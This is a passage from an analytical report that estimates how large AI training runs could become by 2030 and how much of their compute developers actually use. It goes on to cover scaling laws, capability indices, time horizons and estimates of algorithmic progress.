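Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would also need about 120 trillion tokens of data, for a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The largest training sets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024 had around 15 trillion tokens.

Whether 120 trillion tokens exist depends on how strictly the developer filters for quality. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, which would support a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) counts only high-quality public text and estimates about 10 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. Filtering explains much of the gap. FineWeb, a public collection of web text,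 discarded about 85% of its original data. The same filter would leave 75 trillion tokens of the indexed web, and the 1 GW run would have to go through them about one and a half times.

Images and video add to the supply of training data, but estimates of how much vary widely. Epoch AI estimates roughly 400 trillion tokens, counting each image or second of video as about 22 tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate 1 to 10 quadrillion tokens for video alone, but warn that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text.

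Developers can also have models write training data, which can make up for a shortage of data but takes more compute. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, generating good enough data takes about as much compute as training on it, so only half of the 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would go into training the new model. The method is most reliable in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Elsewhere, errors can build up as models learn from other models' output.

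Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of checking. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that succeeded. Much of the compute therefore goes to generating attempts, which is inference.

Generating text takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. Suppose a developer trains on one in eight of the attempts a model generates, and the chips reach 10% utilisation while generating and 30% while training. These numbers are illustrative. Low utilisation is typical of generation because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time reading memory. Generation would then use 73% of the FLOP and 89% of the chips' time, and overall utilisation would be 12%. The 1 GW fleet would deliver 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days instead of 4.6 × 10²⁷.

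Reinforcement learning can use scattered chips that would be awkward to include in ordinary training, because the model's attempts don't depend on each other. Chips at distant sites can generate attempts separately and need only an occasional copy of the updated model. In 8-bit numbers, a model with 6 trillion parameters is about 50 terabits, which Epoch AI's single switch could send in a second.

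Reinforcement learning has its own time limit, however. If an attempt takes an hour and the developer updates the model after each round, 100 days allow only 2,400 rounds, whereas ordinary training on 120 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million takes 2 million steps. With more chips, the developer can run more attempts per round but can't finish a long attempt much sooner. Developers can overlap the rounds by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version. They also need enough problems with answers that software can check, and adding chips doesn't increase the supply of those problems.

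### What could limit runs by 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated separately how large a run each obstacle to that growth would allow.

| Obstacle | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
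| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, with power likely to run short first and chips next. By the formula at the start of this section, one company would need 20 million H100e, as much computing power as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025, and would have to run them for about six and a half months at 30% utilisation.

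Training Llama 3.1 took 27 MW, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, so the larger run would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW. It assumed that American data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, that the largest company would control a third, and that 80% of its share could go to one run, which would provide 8 GW.

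The 30 GW figure now looks too low, because SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new American capacity in 2027 alone, though not all of it will be for AI. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

Estimates of how much power the largest training runs will need in 2030 have also risen, from 1 to 5 GW in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to 4 to 16 GW in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues judge that efforts to build power plants and connect data centres in different regions can probably support runs of about 10 GW, so the upper part of their own range may be out of reach. If all 10 GW went to IT equipment, a mix of chips like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.6 months. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time would take chips about 1.7 times as efficient as that mix, and the GB200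 is already 1.36 times as efficient.

Supplying that much power in one place would be harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest single system would need 9 GW in 2030 if its power demand keeps doubling each year. According to the paper, 2 GW in 2028 is likely to be feasible, but 9 GW would run into severe problems with permits and equipment, which would lead developers to use several sites.

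Bengio and colleagues report that chip production could allow training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, or about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Continuing the growth trend would require only a 10,000-fold increase. Their figure is weak confirmation of Epoch AI's result, because it appears to come from the same study.

Money may matter more than any of these physical limits. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost roughly $160 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, still considers continued growth feasible. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from the trend.

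Another Epoch AI analysis is more pessimistic, because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and an investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, so investors wait longer to see whether one expansion paid off before funding the next. If the current trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with these delays it would arrive around 2035.

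That forecast concerns a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips. So far there is little sign of the slowdown. The analysis assumed, based on OpenAI's spending, that the company's computing power was growing 2.2 times a year. Its spending on computing grew slightly faster than that in 2025, and it planned a still larger increase for 2026. The delays in building factories are harder to avoid. Bengio and colleagues estimate that construction takes three to five years, so a new factory would have to be under construction by about 2027 to supply chips for a run in 2030.

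## How much of that computing power real training runs have used

Few training runs have come close to these limits. Meta's largest known runs used less than a tenth of the chips it had running at the time. GPT-4.5 used somewhere between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's. Grok 4 may have used about 80% of those at xAI (now SpaceXAI), but the evidence is poor.

### Meta: small runs on a large fleet

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on 16,000 H100s. It used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025. Meta never released Behemoth, so strictly this wasn't a final training run, but it shows how large a run the company was willing to attempt.

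Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of 829,000 H100s at the end of 2024, although a note in the same document gives only "over 700k". About 562,000 of them were running, and Meta's frontier AI teams could use about 248,000. Late that year, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said would train frontier models. Behemoth's 32,000 chips were equal to 4% of what Meta owned, 6% of what it had running, 13% of what its frontier AI teams could use and 32% of the number in that cluster.

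The first two percentages are weak evidence of how Meta trains its models, because they include chips that weren't installed yet or that were used to choose posts and advertisements. The 13% is more relevant but also the least certain. Epoch AI estimates the AI teams' share at 124,000 to 480,000 H100e, so Behemoth could have used anywhere from 7% to 26% of it.

The 100,000-chip cluster could have delivered about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Behemoth at more than three times the training compute of GPT-4, or more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Behemoth wasn't far above that figure, it used about an eighth of what the cluster could have delivered. Epoch AI thinks Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one full run.

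Llama 3.1's training run used an estimated 5% to 9% of the chips Meta had running at the time. Its 16,000 chips are only 3% of Meta's fleet at the end of 2024, but the run was over by July, when the fleet was much smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that the fleet grew by about 47% in the last quarter of 2024. If it grew that fast all year, Meta had roughly 180,000 H100e running in the spring and 260,000 in the summer. If it grew at the slower pace of 2025, the summer figure was nearer 340,000.

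### xAI and OpenAI: larger shares

xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. Epoch AI thinks xAI had 20,000 to 60,000 H100e of rented capacity at the end of that year, and it had little else before its own first data centre opened in September. Grok 2, which came out in August, must have taken at least a third of the fleet and possibly nearly all of it.

Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then xAI had 200,000 H100s and similar chips at its Memphis site, and was renting capacity equivalent to perhaps 40,000 more H100s. Running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would deliver 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, close to the Grok 4 estimate.

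The match is weak evidence that xAI used its whole site to train one model, because the estimate apparently drew in part on the size of the cluster. Even an independent estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ wouldn't prove it, because half as many chips could do the same work in 200 days, or in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation.

Epoch AI also puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Spread over 200,000 chips for 100 days, that is about $1.04 per chip-hour, which is below typical rental prices, as expected for a company that owns its chips. But the cost estimate is probably based on the same compute estimate, so it adds little independent evidence.

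Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster used to train GPT-4.5 than about the number of FLOP the training took. It used satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, those ranges give between 0.9 and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a midpoint near 2 × 10²⁶. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later, so it had roughly 200,000 midway through the run.

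| Run | Period | Developer's running fleet (H100e) | H100s in the run | Run size (FLOP) | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | First half of 2024 | 180,000–340,000 | 16,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5–9% |
| GPT-4.5 | Mid-2024 | about 200,000 | 40,000–100,000 | 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶ | 20–50% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Around the start of 2025 | 370,000–780,000 | 32,000 | above 6 × 10²⁵ | 4–9% |
| Grok 4 | First half of 2025 | about 240,000 | 200,000 (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 80% |

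The range for GPT-4.5 is wide because the number of chips used in the run is uncertain. Meta disclosed that number for Behemoth, but the range is still wide because the size of Meta's fleet is uncertain.

xAI's high share isn't surprising for a young company with few customers. Epoch AI thinks xAI spent less on inference than on research and development in 2024, and it had no advertising business of Meta's size to run on the same chips.

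Most models take far less computing power to train than the ones in the table. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and became its main product, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023 could have done that training in 4 to 19 days, again at 30% of their 16-bit peak.

### Where the rest of the research compute goes

Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Training GPT-4.5 may have occupied a third of the company's chips, but only for about four months. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, the run used 185 million H100-hours, or about 10% of all the chip-hours OpenAI had that year. It would have cost about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

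The remaining $4.5 billion or so would have paid for eleven more runs like GPT-4.5. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, developers spend such money on experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a final run, synthetic training data, and models they never release. Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, is one of these unreleased models, so it would count as research if Epoch AI did the same accounting for Meta. A developer that spends a low share on final runs may therefore still train other models of that size.

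Generated training data makes the boundary even less clear. If a large model generates the data for a smaller one, whether to count the large model's compute as part of the smaller model's run is a judgment call.

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI was the only one of its kind until January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went to final training runs. They divided the training compute of each company's models by the useful speed of the chips to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Developers spend the money some months before a release, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

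| Developer | Research and development compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

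A company that follows the leaders ought to need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their publications, study their models or train on their output. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's despite a budget less than a twentieth as large. I wouldn't conclude much from these differences, because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

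Final runs' share of spending also understates their share of the arithmetic. Chips sit idle between experiments, and crashes and debugging waste more time, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy. If final runs account for 10% of spending but reach twice the utilisation of everything else, they do about 18% of the FLOP.

### Why developers stop short of the ceiling

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer choosing a smaller training run than its chips allowed. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's entire fleet could have done that in just over 100 days at 30% of its 16-bit peak. The chips it used for research and development could have done it in about 140 days, but they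 would not have been available for experiments during that time.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its fleet of chips kept growing. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of around 600,000 H100s, which could have delivered 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 used less than 13% of that 100-day capacity.

Epoch AI attributes the choice mainly to better returns from post-training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. In late 2024 developers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining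 and $2 million of post-training match what had taken $200 million of pretraining. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate rests on limited data.

The new methods explain how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could have applied them to a larger model and done better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training needs a lot of testing, and each test is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

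The saving from post-training can't last long. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute in eight months, and further increases would then make the whole run noticeably bigger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Hardware was much less of an obstacle by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's research and development chips could have completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 45 days.

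Serving costs give developers another reason to keep models small. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the training compute would train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, and each token would take about 3.2 times the arithmetic to generate. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference in 2025. Using a model that much larger for all of that inference would add about $17 billion a year, whereas a training run ten times the size of GPT-4.5's would add only about $3.5 billion to training costs. Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller, cheaper one.

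Moving chips from serving customers to training is also expensive. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in the first half of 2026 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. A developer would cut its least valuable work first, so it would lose less than that for each dollar of compute it moved into training, but the loss would have to be much smaller before a giant run looked cheap.

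A very large training run can also produce a disappointing model. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster". Behemoth didn't clearly beat the best rival models either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

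Developers can also hold back a training run for safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Under such an agreement, developers would deliberately train with less computing power than they could.

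### The models of 2026

There seems to be no published figure for the training compute of 2026's frontier models, so the gap between the computing power available and the amount used to train them can't be measured. Epoch AI said in May that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. It extrapolated from earlier releases to project that around 30 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

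OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a different measure of the company's pretraining: the log-perplexity of its models, which scores how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

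The slow period fits the account of GPT-5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. A return to much larger pretraining runs would explain the fast period. But better algorithms or data would also lower the score, and OpenAI credits long-term research as well as investment in compute. Some of the change may also come from the measurement, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. Outsiders don't know how much each of these contributed, so they can't convert the score into FLOP.

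Anthropic's accounts also leave the compute used in its final training runs uncertain, because any estimate depends almost entirely on the share of spending assumed to go to those runs. The company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At $1.70 per H100e-hour and 30% of peak 8-bit throughput, a tenth of that would pay for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of final runs, while MiniMax's share of 22.6% would pay for 1.7 × 10²⁷.

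## Turning extra compute into an estimate of capability

A training run of 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which 1 GW of 2025 hardware could complete in 100 days, would use about nine times the compute estimated for Grok 4. Researchers can predict fairly well how much better the resulting model would be at guessing the next word of a text, but predicting what work it could do is much harder.

### What scaling laws predict

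Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. When researchers train a series of models with more and more compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

loss = E + a ÷ C^γ

C is the training compute in FLOP, and researchers fit a and γ to past training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the avoidable error, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes to the limited size of the model and its training data.

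The avoidable error shrinks slowly as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured γ at 0.093, while the DeepMind researchers behind the Chinchilla rule found 0.154 with different data. Nine times the compute would remove 19% of the avoidable error at the lower γ and 29% at the higher one. Both percentages assume the developer has enough data and balances it well against model size.

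Scaling laws can be wrong outside the range of the experiments behind them. An influential law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 gave the wrong balance between model size and data because it was based on very small models. The error hardly mattered at the scale they had tested. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following the 2020 law needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the Chinchilla rule.

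Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss is a poor guide to its skill, because the loss counts every token equally, including the ones nobody cares about. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Meta's Llama 2 is probably far better than the newer Qwen3 at predicting old forum posts and internet spam. Qwen3 is much more useful because it was trained on vast amounts of mathematics and code instead.

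Long tasks also magnify small differences. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 37%. Post-training can also add skills without improving text prediction, as it mostly did for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Measuring capability directly

A simple alternative is to plot benchmark scores against training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. Fitting one line to all the models therefore overstates the effect of compute, because some of the progress came from better methods. Many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, are missing from the plot because only their developers know how much compute they used. The fit is also useless for very easy or very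 hard tests, because scores can't go above 100% and we can't tell from a test that every model fails when scores will start to rise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 units and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which one of these units is about 22 points. (Since April 2024 the best models have gained about 0.69 units a year, or about 15 ECI points by Epoch AI's estimate.)

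The method assumes a single number can describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images, so two models with the same score can have quite different skills. The scale is also least reliable above today's best models. Almost every model fails the hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these are.

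They then relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Better algorithms and data raise b. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, nine times the compute adds 0.37 units, or about 8 ECI points. Across the three Llama families they used, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the gain between 6 and 10 points. The 1 GW run would use more than a hundred times as much compute as the largest of these models, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

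The time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ho and colleagues convert their capability units into minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

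The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. It fits well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, but an error of 0.2 units in capability changes the horizon by a factor of two. Extrapolating to October 2028, Ho and colleagues get a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that range match their formula only if a week means 168 hours, so the range is 11 to 126 weeks if a week means 40 working hours.

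*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) fits time horizons directly to compute, without using the capability index. It finds that, with algorithms unchanged, the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.454, so nine times the compute makes the horizon 2.7 times as long. Ho and colleagues' two formulas make it four times as long for the same increase. Whitfill and colleagues used only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains levelled off among the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which left the larger models with too little. Correcting for this improved the fit, but some levelling off remained.

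### Effective compute

All these fits have to separate the effects of more compute and better methods. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given capability, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The efficiency gain is hard to measure because developers adopted better methods and bigger clusters at the same time, leaving few large runs with old methods or small runs with new ones to compare. Some estimates also wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one critic has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the growth rate in one well-known estimate by up to a factor of nine.

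*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. This excludes any gains made after pretraining. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute leading models need for the same capability falls sixfold each year. That figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 2 implies a gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20.

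*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures because it measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has already reached it. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the output of larger models, neither of which helps anyone reach a new level of capability.

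MIRI's median across capability levels is a factor of 16 a year, and its weighted average is about 60. The rates for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000, which casts doubt on the method. In the comments on MIRI's analysis, a critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. MIRI's own best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

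| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (1.5–64) | Compute to predict text equally well, pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (2–37) | Compute to reach the same time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | Compute for leading models to reach the same capability |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | Best guess for all training, including after pretraining |
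| MIRI | 16–60 | Least compute to match a capability that already exists |

Estimates near three are common, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of different quantities could easily be similar by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three such quantities: the figure for predicting text, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models.

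The lower estimates apply to the 1 GW run because it would be trying to reach a new level of capability. Ninefold compute is equivalent to about two years of better methods if methods improve threefold a year, or 15 months if they improve sixfold. MIRI's figures are more useful to a government that wants to know how soon a small developer could match today's best model.

### Gains that appear only at scale

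Effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with old and new designs. Most of the improvements saved little, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was 7.9 times.

The big exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and now underlies nearly all language models. Its advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times over the range of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they include multiplies it by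 2.6, for a total of about 3,400 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

On this account, much of the apparently steady algorithmic progress came from using a couple of old ideas in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

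The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in the slope of scaling laws over time and found almost none, but it relied on published results from many developers, which may be too noisy to show the effect.

Better data is another explanation for gains that seem too fast for the number of new algorithms. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models on every combination of seven public datasets and seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for the same benchmark scores by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year for six years), which is less than the 44 expected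 from multiplying the two factors.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters this much in the largest runs. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, but a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. They think research on model design mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An efficiency estimate from small runs doesn't include that benefit.

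If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the usual estimates imply. Some of the improvement credited to algorithms would not have happened without larger training runs, so the contributions of algorithms and compute can't be fully separated.

### From FLOP to ECI points

A simple conversion treats the extra compute as a number of years of normal progress. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year:

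years of growth = ln(4.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶) ÷ ln(5) = 1.4

1.4 years × 15 points = about 21 points

That gain is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it includes all the progress that normally happens in 1.4 years, whether or not it came from compute. If compute accounts for half of that progress, the gain is about 10 points, a little less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Half may still be too high. Ho and colleagues' formula gave about 8 points for the same increase. GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, and so at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. By the same formula, a tenfold increase in compute accounts for only 0.39 of the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 37%.

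The choice of baseline matters even more than the share.

| Assumption | Increase in compute | Gain if compute explains all progress | Gain if it explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 as the baseline | 9.2 times | 21 points | 10 points |
| The same, with the new run in 16-bit arithmetic | 4.6 times | 14 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4.5 as the baseline (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 23 times | 29 points | 15 points |
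| Largest run since Grok 4 growing fivefold a year to October 2026 | 1.2 times | 2 points | 1 point |

If the largest training runs have kept growing at the usual rate since Grok 4, the biggest is now about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and has used up nearly all of the gain. Outsiders can't check this without published figures for 2026 models. Developers also have far more hardware than they did in 2025, which raises the limit on run size again.

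Grok 4 is also an awkward baseline because GPT-5 scored 0.14 units (about 3 ECI points) higher with less than half the estimated compute. Adding 21 points to Grok 4's score therefore gives a lower forecast than adding them to the score of the best model at the time.

The rate of 15 points a year could also change. Ho and colleagues find that capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. At the earlier rate, 1.4 years of progress would amount to about 11 points instead of 21. The faster period includes the arrival of reasoning models and their heavier use of reinforcement learning. For that reason, a forecast made in September 2024 from the trend up to then would have been slightly too low.

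A larger pretraining run wouldn't automatically bring more of these gains, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that extra pretraining compute still helps. I would estimate a gain of 6 to 10 points over Grok 4 for the 1 GW run. The gain might be 21 points if methods also kept improving at their recent pace.

### If compute grows more slowly

Other forecasts estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI capability. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments, and that experiments need compute. Under these assumptions, compute drives progress through both larger training runs and better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

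OpenAI's own spending projections show growth slowing from about 2028. By this method, that slowdown would delay a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. Delays also grow if returns to compute diminish. With the curve that best fits the data, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

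The model's main weakness is that its conclusion follows closely from its assumptions. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so we can't tell from that record what would happen if only one of them slowed down. The assumption that researchers don't matter is less important. When Whitfill and colleagues include the number of researchers and let it keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

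The dates also depend heavily on how fast horizons were growing before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months, but METR saw signs that it had shortened to about four months in 2024. If GPT-5's horizon was three hours in August 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027. That is before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown wouldn't delay this milestone.

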